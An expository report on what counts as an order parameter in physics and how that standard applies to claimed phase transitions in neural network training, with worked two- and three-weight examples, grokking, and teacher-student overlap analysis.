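# Order Parameters for Claimed Phase Transitions in Neural Network Training

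## What an order parameter is in physics

An order parameter is a large-scale quantity that distinguishes one phase of a system from another. In the standard case, it is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. The idea comes from the physics of phase transitions, such as the freezing of water or the loss of magnetism in hot iron. Neural network researchers have borrowed it to describe the sudden changes in behavior that networks sometimes show during training. Papers often call such a change a phase transition and plot one quantity to show it, but a steep curve alone does not make that quantity an order parameter in the physics sense.

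Four machine learning terms recur in this report. The loss is a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones, and training lowers it. A training step is one small adjustment of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Weight decay is a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples the network did not train on.

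### The magnet

Iron loses its magnetism above about 770 °C and regains it on cooling. The Ising model, a very simple model with the same behavior, represents the iron as a grid of sites, each holding a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighboring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. The magnetization m is the average of all the spins. It is 1 if every spin points up, −1 if every spin points down, and 0 if equal numbers point up and down.

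Temperature is the control parameter, a setting that the experimenter holds fixed while the system settles and changes between runs. Heat flips spins at random, while the coupling between neighbors aligns them. Above a critical temperature, the random flipping prevents alignment across the grid and m is zero, but below it the alignment spreads through the whole grid and m is nonzero.

With no external magnetic field, turning over every spin in the model leaves the energy unchanged. This up-down symmetry is why the magnetization of a large hot magnet is zero and not just small. Above the critical temperature there is only one settled state. Turning every spin over must give that same state back, so it has, on average, as many spins up as down. Below the critical temperature there are two settled states, one mostly up and one mostly down, and a small stray field usually determines which one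 the magnet ends up in. Physicists call it symmetry breaking when a system settles in a state less symmetric than the rules that govern it.

Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, maps a magnet's phases against temperature and external field. The order parameter is the magnetization throughout, but the kind of transition depends on which of the two settings changes. If the field is zero and the temperature falls, the magnetization grows continuously from zero, starting at the critical temperature. If the temperature stays below critical and the field changes from slightly up to slightly down, the magnetization jumps from a positive value to the opposite negative one.

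### Landau's expansion

In 1937 Lev Landau described these transitions with a short polynomial that approximates the free energy F(m). The free energy combines the energy of a magnet at magnetization m with the number of spin arrangements that produce that m. Apart from a factor of temperature, F(m) is the negative logarithm of the probability of m, so the most probable m is the one that minimizes F. In work on neural networks, the negative log-probability is called the action and plays the same role.

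Near the critical point m is small, so a few powers of m suffice. The up-down symmetry rules out odd powers, which would change sign when the spins turn over. That leaves

F(m) = a m² + b m⁴, with b positive.

The coefficient a changes sign at the critical temperature T_c, and close to it a = a₀(T − T_c), with a₀ positive. At the lowest point of F the slope is zero:

2am + 4bm³ = 0, so m = 0 or m² = −a/(2b).

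Above T_c, a is positive, the second solution does not exist, and the curve has a single valley at m = 0. Below T_c, m = 0 becomes a hilltop between two valleys at

m = ±√( a₀(T_c − T) / (2b) ).

The magnetization therefore grows as the square root of the distance below T_c. In units where a₀/(2b) is 1, a temperature 0.01 below T_c gives m = 0.1, and 0.04 below gives m = 0.2. The curve leaves zero with infinite slope. This is a second-order transition, meaning that the order parameter grows continuously from zero, with a kink at the critical point.

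The square root is only an approximation. Johannes van der Waals's theory of fluids gives the same power, and Kadanoff recounts that van der Waals already knew the measured data fit a power of about one third. The approach is one of the mean-field theories, which replace each spin's fluctuating neighbors with their average, and this can cause a more serious error. For spins along a single line, mean-field theory predicts a transition that does not exist, because at any temperature above absolute zero random flips break the chain somewhere and destroy the overall alignment. A polynomial with the right shape therefore does not prove that a real system has a transition.

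An added term turns the smooth growth into a jump. Let the fourth-order term be negative, and add a positive sixth-order term so that F still rises at large m. With simple numbers,

F(m) = a m² − 2m⁴ + m⁶.

At a = 1 this equals m²(1 − m²)², which is zero at m = 0 and m = ±1 and positive everywhere else, so it has three equally deep minima. For a slightly above 1, the minimum at m = 0 is the lowest, and for a slightly below 1, the outer two are. As a falls through 1, the order parameter therefore jumps from 0 to ±1 without passing through the values between. This is a first-order transition, and the jump occurs because two separate states exchange stability.

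The outer valleys appear when a falls to 4/3, before the jump, and the valley at zero lasts until a reaches 0, after the jump. Between these values, a system can stay in the less stable state, as water does when it remains liquid below its freezing point. In systems without up-down symmetry, a cubic term has a similar effect, and Landau's theory generally predicts a jump. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, use both the fourth-order and the sixth-order polynomial to explain transitions in a small neural network, with the number of training examples in place of temperature.

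The two kinds of transition also differ in how much warning they give. Add a weak external field h, which contributes −hm to the free energy. The slope condition becomes 2am + 4bm³ = h. The susceptibility, written χ, is the change in the order parameter per unit change in the field, and differentiating the condition gives

χ = 1 / (2a + 12bm²).

Above T_c, where m = 0, the susceptibility is 1/(2a). Below T_c, where m² = −a/(2b), it is 1/(4|a|). Lecture notes from the University of Mississippi give the same two formulas in slightly different units. Both expressions grow without bound as a approaches zero, so a magnet close to its critical point responds strongly to tiny fields, and its magnetization fluctuates widely on its own. A first-order transition need not show this growth. In the sixth-order example, the susceptibility in the valley at m = 0 is only 1/2 at the point where that valley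 stops being the lowest.

### Why the system has to be large

Strictly speaking, no finite magnet at a nonzero temperature has a phase transition. Kadanoff's argument starts from the probability of any arrangement of spins, which is proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the arrangement's energy. The sum of these exponentials over all arrangements is Z, and the free energy of the whole system is −T log Z. Each exponential varies smoothly with temperature and field. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth, and so is the logarithm of a smooth positive function, so the free energy can't have a kink or jump. Only an infinite sum can produce one. The matter was still contentious in 1937, when the physicist Hendrik Kramers, chairing a meeting in memory of van der Waals, put to a vote whether such a sum could explain a sharp transition.

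The average value of a single spin in a field h is tanh(h/T), a smooth S-shaped curve through zero. A larger grid below its critical temperature gives a steeper curve, but at any temperature above zero, only an infinite grid gives a true step. At T = 0, even the single spin's curve becomes a step.

Finite size also affects the order parameter. Given enough time, a small magnet with no external field switches between its up and down states, so its long-run average magnetization is zero at every temperature. The larger the magnet, the longer it stays in one state. Physicists therefore define the magnetization of the ordered phase by taking the system size to infinity first and then the field to zero.

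Landau's polynomial does not include system size, yet its minimum has a kink. Lavie and colleagues include size by writing the probability of a value m as proportional to exp[−Λ s(m)], where s(m) is a smooth curve like Landau's and Λ is a number that grows with the system. Suppose two minima of s differ in depth by 0.01. When Λ is 100, the deeper minimum is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and the system spends plenty of time in both. When Λ is 10,000, the ratio is about 10⁴³. The curve s is smooth at every size. The jump occurs when the system switches from one minimum to the other, and it is perfectly sharp only when Λ is infinite. In their network, Λ is the length of the input sequence multiplied by a scaling factor, so the large quantity need not be the number of neurons.

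This limit of ever more components is the large-system limit, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit. A crossover is a fast change that stays smooth however large the system becomes, though at any one size it can look just like a transition.

Physicists tell the two apart by comparing systems of several sizes, a method known as finite-size scaling. They usually compare the height of the peak in the susceptibility. According to *Critical point in the QCD phase diagram* (2015), this height grows in proportion to the volume at a first-order transition, as a smaller power of the volume at a second-order one, and not at all at a crossover. Binder cumulants, which are ratios of averages of powers of m, serve the same purpose.

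Studies of quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons, have distinguished first-order transitions from crossovers by comparing the peak across volumes, which a plot from a single grid could not do. In simulations of hot gluons without quarks, the peak grows in proportion to volume (*Lattice QCD*, 2014), so the transition is first-order. With quarks at their physical masses the peak is still pronounced, but *QCD Thermodynamics* (2007) found that it did not grow across volumes that differ by a factor of ten, and concluded that the change is a crossover. The 2015 study repeated the test under an extremely strong magnetic field, on two grids whose volumes differ by a factor of 3.4. A first-order transition would have more than tripled the peak, but the peak did not grow.

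### Transitions without a broken symmetry

Order parameters usually describe phases with a broken symmetry. *Order Parameters, Broken Symmetry, and Topology* (Sethna, 1992) classifies a phase by first identifying the broken symmetry, then defining an order parameter that labels which of the possible asymmetric states the material is in. Water breaks a symmetry when it freezes, because the liquid looks the same, on average, after any rotation or shift, while ice looks the same only after certain ones. Oil and water, by contrast, are one phase, because a chemist can turn oil smoothly into water by adding alcohol to the oil and then water to the alcohol.

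The symmetry also helps to find the right quantity, which is not always the obvious one. In an antiferromagnet, neighboring spins point in opposite directions, so the ordinary magnetization is zero in both the ordered and disordered phases. The order parameter is a magnetization that counts alternate sites with opposite sign. In a liquid crystal display, the long molecules line up along a common axis, but either end of a molecule may point forward. Averaging their directions would give zero even in perfect alignment, so the order parameter has to describe the axis without distinguishing between the two directions along it.

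Boiling breaks no symmetry, because liquid and vapor are equally symmetric and only their density distinguishes them. At ordinary pressure, water turns to steam at 100 °C, and its density falls by a factor of more than a thousand in a first-order jump. Kadanoff takes the order parameter to be the density minus its value at the critical point, the temperature and pressure at which the jump disappears. The lecture notes *Introduction to phase behaviour and enhanced fluctuations* use the difference between the liquid and vapor densities. Water can also go from liquid to vapor without a phase transition if the pressure rises above its critical value, then the temperature rises above its own, and then the pressure falls again.

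Kadanoff argues that when a material behaves in qualitatively different ways in two regions of its phase diagram, a transition must lie somewhere between them. This inference is safe when a symmetry separates the regions, because a state either has a symmetry or lacks it. Without one, a smooth path may connect the regions, as with water and steam. So if a network memorizes under one setting and generalizes under another, that difference alone doesn't show that a phase transition lies between them.

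Some transitions lack a local order parameter, meaning one that can be measured in small regions and averaged over the sample. When a thin film of helium becomes superfluid, vortices in it bind into pairs, but no local average goes from zero to a fixed nonzero value. The two phases differ in how quickly correlations between points weaken with distance. Fractional quantum Hall liquids, which electrons form in strong magnetic fields, are distinct phases that have the same symmetry. Physicists distinguish them by properties of the whole system.

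### The looser definition in machine learning

Recent writing on neural networks often uses a much looser definition. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines an order parameter as a single statistic that is small in one regime and large in another. It is near zero when a network has memorized its training examples and near one when it has learned the rule behind them. In the analogy described in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), training time, learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or model scale may take the place of temperature, and generalization accuracy may take the place of magnetization. Learning rate and scale are settings in the physicist's sense, but training time is not, because the network is still changing as training proceeds.

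A definition that only requires an order parameter to go from small to large is too broad. The single spin meets it despite having no phases, since its average is about 0.1 when h/T is 0.1 and 0.995 when h/T is 3. The definition omits the large-system limit, which is needed to distinguish a transition from a crossover. Lavie and colleagues use the term in the stricter sense, for the coordinate in which the probability concentrates as the system grows, so being a summary statistic is not enough.

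Zhao notes that experiments on grokking, in which generalization arrives long after a network has fitted its training data, usually have no large-system limit built in. He therefore wants evidence that the change becomes sharper or more stable as width, data or compute varies. He also warns that thresholds can make gradual change look sudden. A network's probability for the correct answer can climb from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while its accuracy stays at zero, if some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. A small further increase can then make accuracy jump. For that reason, he finds an order parameter most convincing when it differs from the metric it is supposed to explain.

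Five questions follow for any quantity that a paper puts forward as an order parameter.

1. What does the experimenter vary? For the magnet it is temperature or field, with time to settle at each value.
2. What distinguishes the phases? There should be two kinds of settled state, each of which persists over a range of settings, and the quantity should tell them apart.
3. Which symmetry breaks, if any? "None" is an acceptable answer, as boiling shows, but it removes the simplest reason to expect a sharp boundary.
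4. Which limit sharpens the change? For the magnet it is the number of spins. For a network it might be width, input length or amount of data, and the evidence is a comparison of several sizes.
5. Is the quantity independent of the metric that it is supposed to explain? A jump in test accuracy cannot explain itself.

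## Changing a setting versus waiting: a worked example

Most claimed phase transitions in neural networks come from plots with training time on the horizontal axis, whereas a magnet's phase diagram has temperature there. A network with two weights can show how much this difference matters, because simple formulas describe how the network changes both with training time and with a setting.

The network multiplies its input by a weight u and the result by a weight v. The correct output is s times the input, where s is a positive number that measures the strength of the signal in the data. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the loss with weight decay of strength γ is

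ℓ(u, v) = ½(s − uv)² + (γ/2)(u² + v²).

The first term is smallest when uv = s, the second when both weights are zero.

### Changing the weight decay

For any given product uv, the penalty u² + v² is smallest when the two weights have the same size. Since s is positive, they should also have the same sign. Setting u = v = w gives

ℓ = ½s² − (s − γ)w² + ½w⁴.

Apart from the constant, this is Landau's fourth-order polynomial with a = γ − s and b = ½. Its lowest points are at w = ±√(s − γ) when γ is below s, and at w = 0 otherwise. With s = 1, the best weight is ±0.71 at γ = 0.5, ±0.1 at γ = 0.99, and 0 when γ is 1 or more.

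Reversing the sign of both weights leaves the loss unchanged, so below γ = s there are two equally good states, and the network settles in one of them. A sign symmetry breaks at γ = s, with w as the order parameter and weight decay as the control parameter. The product q = uv also has a kink there, but it grows linearly, as q = s − γ, and is the same in both states, so the broken symmetry has no effect on the network's output.

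In wider networks, the choice of sign becomes a choice of direction. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) analyzes linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights and add. With one input, one output and two hidden neurons, the best weights form a closed loop of equally good solutions.

A system of only two numbers can have a kink because minimizing a loss exactly corresponds to zero temperature, where even a single spin has a step. In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Ziyin and Ueda (2022) start from a probability proportional to e^(−ℓ/T) and let T go to zero, which turns the free energy into the minimum of the loss.

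Noise rounds the kink if the weights fluctuate with probability proportional to e^(−Λℓ), where Λ = 1/T. At γ = s the exact minimum is w = 0, but the typical size of w is about 0.22 when Λ is 100 and 0.022 when Λ is a million. The rounding extends over a range of γ roughly 1/√Λ wide, which is 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second. The average of w itself is zero at every γ, as in a small magnet that keeps switching between up and down. The transition sharpens as Λ, the factor multiplying the loss, grows, even though the number of weights stays fixed. The number of training examples can play the role of Λ if the loss is a sum over examples and the weight decay grows in proportion.

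### Waiting at a fixed weight decay

Now hold γ fixed and train. In gradient flow, the idealized version of training with very small steps, each weight moves downhill at a rate equal to the slope of the loss:

du/dt = v(s − uv) − γu, and the same for v with the letters exchanged.

If the weights start equal they stay equal, and weight decay shrinks any initial difference between u² and v² exponentially. The product then obeys

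dq/dt = 2q(s − γ − q).

For γ below s and a small positive start q₀, the solution is a logistic curve that ends at q∞ = s − γ:

q(t) = q∞ / [1 + (q∞/q₀ − 1) e^(−2q∞t)].

This curve is smooth. It reaches half its final value at t = ln(q∞/q₀ − 1)/(2q∞) and takes ln(81)/(2q∞) to climb from 10% to 90% of that value. When s − γ = 1, it reaches the halfway point at about t = 6.9 if q₀ = 10⁻⁶ and t = 13.8 if q₀ = 10⁻¹², but the climb takes about 2.2 in both cases.

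Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived this equation without weight decay in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They showed that, from suitable starting weights, a linear network with one hidden layer splits into independent modes, each a pattern that links inputs to outputs. Each mode has its own strength s and logistic curve, and stronger modes rise first. From a start of 10⁻⁶, a mode of strength 1 is half learned at t = 6.9 and a mode of strength 0.5 at t = 13.1, so the loss falls in two stages. The formula was also a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights, and for a network with the S-shaped tanh activation function on the same task. They expected the match with nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

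On a linear plot, q stays near zero for a long time, climbs quickly and levels off. The first plateau is a gradual departure from a saddle of the loss at u = v = 0, although it looks like a settled phase before a transition. The loss falls from this point along u = v and rises along u = −v, and a network that starts close to it begins to leave at once. With s − γ = 1, q doubles about every 0.35 units of time from the start, so on a logarithmic axis the plateau is a straight rising line, with no break where the takeoff appears on the linear plot.

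### What a small start makes sharp

Starting closer to zero lengthens the plateau but does not steepen the climb. The climb takes 32% as long as the time to reach the half-way point when q₀ is 10⁻⁶, and 16% as long when q₀ is 10⁻¹². The ratio falls to 10% when q₀ is about 10⁻¹⁹. As q₀ goes to zero, the curve plotted against training steps keeps the same slope and moves to the right, though it approaches a true step function if time is divided by the delay.

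Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved a result of this kind for networks in which each input has its own pair of weights. At any fixed time, the weights go to zero as their starting size α goes to zero. If time is instead measured in units of ln(1/α), the path converges to one that stays at a saddle, then jumps to another, and repeats this until it reaches a solution that fits the data.

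They compare this path with the Lasso, a standard method that minimizes the loss plus λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The same network settles to the Lasso solution when trained with weight decay of strength λ, because the smallest possible penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) for a pair of weights with product q is λ|q|. The Lasso solution changes continuously as λ varies, but the path through time jumps. Each jump also depends on the slope of the loss added up over all of training so far, whereas the Lasso solution at a given λ does not depend on earlier values of λ.

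Shrinking the initialization toward zero therefore makes the timing and order of events sharper relative to the total wait. It does not create a second settled state or a kink in the equation of motion, and the limit is in the distance from a saddle rather than the size of the system.

The transition in γ is visible in the time curves, but only across several runs at different settings. The table gives values for s = 1 and an initial q of 10⁻⁶.

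| Weight decay γ | Final product q | Half-way time | 10–90% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 58 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 461 | 220 |

Both times grow without bound as γ approaches s. Physicists call this critical slowing down, and Ladewig and colleagues also describe it in wider networks with one hidden layer. At γ = s, the equation becomes dq/dt = −2q², and q falls toward zero as 1/(2t) instead of exponentially.

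The delay can mislead even an experimenter who varies γ. Suppose every run stops at t = 50. Networks with γ above about 0.88 have not yet reached half their final value, so the threshold appears to be near 0.88 instead of 1. With runs ten times as long, it appears to be near 0.99. If an apparent threshold shifts when training lasts longer, its position depends at least partly on the delay.

### Three weights and a jump

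Add a third weight, so that the network multiplies its input three times. With all three weights equal to u, the loss is

ℓ(u) = ½(s − u³)² + (3γ/2)u².

Take s = 1. The slope is zero at u = 0 and wherever γ = u(1 − u³). Near zero, the penalty grows as u² while the gain from fitting the data grows only as u³, so u = 0 is a local minimum for every positive γ. A second minimum exists only when γ is below 0.472, the maximum of u(1 − u³). The two minima have the same loss, ½, when u³ = ½ and γ = ½ · (½)^(1/3) ≈ 0.397. As γ rises through 0.397, the product in the network with the lowest loss jumps from ½ to 0.

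This is a first-order transition, like the one in Landau's sixth-order polynomial. It too breaks a symmetry. Reversing the signs of any two weights leaves the product unchanged, so the learned state has four equivalent copies.

At the transition, γ = 0.397, a barrier about 0.034 high separates the two states. Gradient flow can't cross it, so the network doesn't switch states there. The measured threshold instead depends on the direction of the sweep, an effect physicists call hysteresis. If an experimenter slowly raises γ on a trained network, the network stays in the learned state until γ = 0.472, where that minimum disappears. If the experimenter then lowers γ, the network stays at zero all the way down to γ = 0.

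Initialization matters for the same reason. At γ = 0.2 the learned state has a loss of about 0.28, compared with 0.5 for the zero state, but if the three equal weights start below about 0.20, they shrink to zero and stay there. Ziyin and Ueda saw this in a linear network with two hidden layers. They trained it from random weights with a standard deviation of either 0.3 or 0.01, and across a wide range of γ the network got stuck in the worse state from one of the two initializations.

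The third weight also lengthens the wait. Without weight decay, the product follows dq/dt = 3q^(4/3)(s − q), a case of the formula that Saxe and colleagues found for any depth. If every weight starts at 0.001, the two-weight network is half trained at t = 6.9. The three-weight network reaches that point at about t = 1,000, and its climb from 10% to 90% trained takes 2.0 units of time. On a plot of the whole run, that climb looks like a vertical step, although γ was zero throughout and no setting changed.

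Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend these delays to networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, also without weight decay. If r layers, counted from the input, start with weights of small size ε and the remaining layers start at ordinary size, the time to leave the saddle depends on r:

- for r = 1, it does not depend on ε
- for r = 2, it grows as log(1/ε)
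- for r = 3 or more, it grows as 1/ε^(r−2)

The number of layers affects only the constants. The result requires some average correlation between inputs and targets. They also found that if the network has a single output, several features of the target leave the saddle together, so the staged learning seen in linear networks with many outputs does not automatically apply.

### What depth determines

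The two-weight and three-weight networks are the simplest cases of a set of theorems by Ziyin and Ueda. The theorems cover linear networks of any width with one output, weight decay and random noise in the hidden neurons. They concern L(γ), the lowest loss that any weights can reach at a given γ. Ziyin and Ueda call a transition nth-order if the nth derivative of L is the lowest one that jumps.

With no hidden layer there is no transition, because the one-weight version has its minimum at w = s/(1 + γ), which shrinks smoothly as γ grows and never reaches zero.

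A network with one hidden layer has a second-order transition at γ = ‖E[xy]‖, the length of the average of input times target. In the two-weight network this length is s, and L(γ) equals ½s² − ½(s − γ)² below the transition and ½s² above it. At the transition, the slope is continuous but the second derivative jumps from −1 to 0.

Networks with two or more hidden layers have a first-order transition at some positive γ, but the paper gives no general formula for that value. In the three-weight network, the slope of the loss L drops from about 0.94 to 0 at γ = 0.397. L itself does not jump at any finite depth, and this result also covers ordinary nonlinear networks.

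In their experiments, a linear network with one hidden layer changed phase near γ = 0.45, as predicted, and one with two hidden layers changed near 0.15. Tanh networks had transitions of the same orders. They trained the deeper tanh network from three different starting scales and kept the lowest loss, because a single run could end in the wrong minimum. They note that the theory may fail for ReLU, an activation function with a corner at zero.

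The theorems hold for narrow networks as well as wide ones, which the two researchers consider an advantage over theories that require infinite size. It also means that the sharpness of the transition comes from exact minimization, whereas real training has noise. Their formal definition of an order parameter is weaker than the physical one: b(w) qualifies if some function of b and γ has L(γ) as its minimum over the weights. Taken literally, this definition excludes nothing, because the function could equal L(γ) whatever b is. The order parameter they actually use, the norm of the last layer divided by the width, is much better justified because it is zero in one phase and nonzero in the other. In the one-hidden-layer experiment, it also grew as the square root of the distance from the transition.

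Ladewig and colleagues extend the analysis to many outputs. The order parameters are then the singular values of the network's overall matrix, one for each independent pattern in the data. As γ falls, a network with one hidden layer learns the patterns in order of strength, each through a separate second-order transition. Deeper networks go through a series of first-order transitions. The exact results assume that data is unlimited and that the correlations among inputs align in a particular way with those between inputs and outputs.

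### Escape by noise

A network in the worse of two minima can leave if something pushes it over the barrier. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that grokking is such an escape. The push would come from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples at each step. They treat the resulting noise as heat, with an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The average escape time τ should then follow the Arrhenius law from chemistry:

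ln τ = constant + ΔE/T_eff,

where ΔE is the height of the barrier. The exponential makes the wait very sensitive to settings. If ΔE/T_eff is 5, doubling the batch size raises it to 10 and makes the wait about 150 times as long.

They tested this on a linear network with three weight matrices and two features, of strengths 0.9 and 0.8. The loss for each feature has the same form as the loss of the three-weight network. At γ = 0.32, networks with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. Networks that had learned only the stronger feature at the start took about 5,500 epochs to learn the other, and networks that had learned neither took more than 10,000 to learn both. When they varied the learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs at each value, ln τ was nearly linear in batch size divided by learning rate (R² = 0.991).

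A separate run used only 25 training examples and γ = 0.0025. Training error dropped quickly to a plateau while test error stayed higher. After about 1,500 epochs, test error fell sharply toward training error. This resembles grokking, except that the network could not memorize its training examples and the experimenters had deliberately placed it in the trapped state.

Several of the numbers do not fit the explanation. For a feature of strength s, the two minima have equal loss at γ = (s/2)^(4/3), which is about 0.295 for the weaker feature. At γ = 0.32 the trapped state has the lower loss, although Ersoy and Wiesner describe the other minimum as the global one. The slope of their fitted line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 they calculate for the easiest route. (Their formula gives about 0.028 at these settings, not 0.003.) They attribute the 50-fold gap to the many other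 directions in weight space, but the correction they write down is proportional to temperature, so dividing it by T_eff leaves a constant that shifts the line without changing its slope. In the 25-example run, the same formula gives a barrier of only about 10⁻⁸, so very small starting weights may explain that delay better than a barrier does.

However, *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (Wang and Jacot, 2023) proves that some jumps can't be reversed in deep linear networks that fill in the missing entries of a matrix. For small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can jump from a solution with more independent patterns to one with fewer, but has zero probability of jumping back. The three-weight network shows why. The data pull on each weight with a force proportional to the product of the other two. When all three weights are zero, the whole force vanishes, including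 its random part, whereas thermal noise would move the weights wherever they are. Wang and Jacot conclude that it is inadequate to treat SGD as motion in a heat bath, the assumption behind the Arrhenius law.

Their theorem does not directly cover the 2026 experiments, which used different data and, in most runs, much stronger weight decay. Still, the straight-line fit supports a rule about delays in one small model more strongly than it supports the proposed mechanism. Ziyin and Ueda avoided the difficulty in their own runs by adding Gaussian noise to every step. In networks with two or more hidden layers, the loss then rose slowly before it dropped, as expected when a network climbs over a barrier.

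If noise-driven escape does occur, a sudden change during training is related to a first-order transition in γ, but the two are not equivalent. The transition creates the trap, and the trap delays escape. But in the three-weight network the zero state is a trap at every γ between 0 and 0.397, so a sudden escape during one run gives little information about where the transition is.

### When time can stand in for a setting

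Time can serve as a control parameter if a setting drifts slowly enough for the system to follow it. If γ falls gradually during training and the weights always have time to settle, each moment corresponds to one value of γ, and a plot against time is a relabeled phase diagram. But settling takes longest near the transition. In the two-weight network with s = 1, suppose γ falls at a steady rate from 1.2. A small q shrinks while γ is above 1 and grows once γ is below 1. By the time γ reaches 0.8, the growth has only just made up for the shrinkage, so q is back at its tiny starting value, although its settled value there is 0.2. A slower sweep does not help, because it lengthens both stages equally. Only noise, or something else that keeps q from becoming too small, brings the takeoff closer to γ = 1.

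In online learning, every training example is new, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data used, which is a legitimate control parameter. In Bayesian learning, the distribution of weights for a given number of examples is fixed, regardless of their order, but the weights that SGD reaches after the same number of examples also depend on the initial weights and the step size.

The strongest case for time comes from Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*. They train a large random matrix W to match a target matrix that contains a single pattern. With unlimited data, each step replaces W by (1 − ε)W + εW*, where ε is the step size and W* the target. The random part of W shrinks while the pattern grows. The eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions, at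 first form one continuous band. At a critical time t_c, one eigenvalue leaves the band, and its direction begins to align with the pattern. Solving their threshold condition for time gives

(1 − ε)^t_c = 1/(1 + σr^(1/4)),

where σ sets the size of the initial random weights and r is the ratio of the matrix's height to its width. For a square matrix with σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, t_c is about 69 steps.

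In the limit of infinitely large matrices, the alignment is zero before t_c and nonzero after it, so this transition has both an order parameter and a large-system limit. Time can stand in for temperature because the matrix at every step is a random matrix plus a pattern, and the strengths of both are known functions of time. The actual control parameter is the ratio of the two strengths, which an experimenter could also set directly, without any training. The transition is not visible in the loss, which falls by the same 2% at every step.

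## Overlaps between weight vectors

Neural network theorists have treated overlaps, the inner products of weight vectors, as order parameters for longer than any other quantity. Two vectors of length 1 have an overlap of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Physicists have calculated with overlaps since at least the 1990s, mostly for problems where they know exactly what the network has to learn.

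### A student and a teacher

In the teacher-student setting, a network with fixed weights, the teacher, labels the training examples, and a second network, the student, learns from them. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, solved this problem for soft committee machines, two-layer networks that simply add up the outputs of their hidden units. A student with K hidden units computes

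σ(ξ) = g(x₁) + … + g(x_K), with x_i = J_i·ξ.

Here ξ is an input with N components, J_i is the weight vector of unit i, and g is the S-shaped function erf(x/√2). The teacher has the same form, with weight vectors B_n and y_n = B_n·ξ. There are three sets of overlaps:

- R_in = J_i·B_n, between student and teacher
- Q_ik = J_i·J_k, within the student
- T_nm = B_n·B_m, within the teacher, which never change

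The generalization error ε is half the squared difference between the two outputs, averaged over new inputs. Both outputs depend on the input only through the x's and y's. If the components of ξ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the x's and y's are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, so their covariances, which are the overlaps, determine their distribution. For instance, the average of x_i y_n is J_i·B_n, because products of different input components average to zero. Two students with the same R and Q therefore have the same error, even if their individual weights differ. For independent inputs that are not Gaussian, the central limit theorem gives the same result when N is large and no small group of weights dominates.

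For this choice of g, the average is

ε = (1/π) [ Σ arcsin( Q_ik / √((1+Q_ii)(1+Q_kk)) ) + Σ arcsin( T_nm / √((1+T_nn)(1+T_mm)) ) − 2 Σ arcsin( R_in / √((1+Q_ii)(1+T_nn)) ) ],

with each sum over all pairs of units. A two-unit student with 1,000 inputs has 2,000 weights, but for a given teacher its error depends on only seven numbers, four in R and three in Q.

### The plateau and the escape

Saad and Solla trained the student online, with a new example at every step. Each example moves student vector i by (η/N)δ_i ξ, where η sets the learning rate and δ_i is the slope of g at x_i times the teacher's output minus the student's. Taking the inner product of this step with B_n shows that R_in changes by (η/N)δ_i y_n. A single example barely changes the overlaps when N is large, so the randomness averages out over many examples. With time t measured as examples seen divided by N, the overlaps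 obey

dR_in/dt = η⟨δ_i y_n⟩

dQ_ik/dt = η⟨δ_i x_k⟩ + η⟨δ_k x_i⟩ + η²⟨δ_i δ_k⟩,

where the angle brackets are averages over inputs. The last term comes from the squared length of the input, which is close to N. All the averages again involve only Gaussian variables, so they depend on R, Q and T alone, and the equations are closed. A short companion paper, *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, writes them out in full.

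In their example, with three units in each network, the error dropped quickly to a plateau, stayed there for a long time, and then fell to zero. For small η and perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, every student unit on the plateau has the same overlap with every teacher unit, R = 1/√(K(2K−1)). The student vectors coincide, with Q = 1/(2K−1).

With two units, the teacher vectors can be drawn as (1, 0) and (0, 1). On the plateau, both student vectors are (0.408, 0.408), pointing halfway between them.

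| State | R₁₁ | R₁₂ | R₂₁ | R₂₂ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.0116 |
| After escape | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After escape, other labeling | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A student with zero weights has an error of 0.33, so most of the improvement comes before the plateau, while the units are still interchangeable.

Swapping the labels of two hidden units never changes a network's output. The swap leaves the plateau state unchanged but turns one of the two final states into the other. Escape from the plateau, called specialization, therefore breaks this permutation symmetry, and small differences in the starting weights determine which student unit copies which teacher unit.

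The overlaps in R are not zero on the plateau, so none of them is an order parameter by itself, and the right quantity is the difference between two of them. Let R now stand for a student unit's overlap with the teacher unit it eventually matches, and S for its overlap with any other teacher unit. Then R − S is 0 on the plateau and 1 at the end of training. It starts to change before the error does, because a small difference between R and S leaves the error unchanged to first order.

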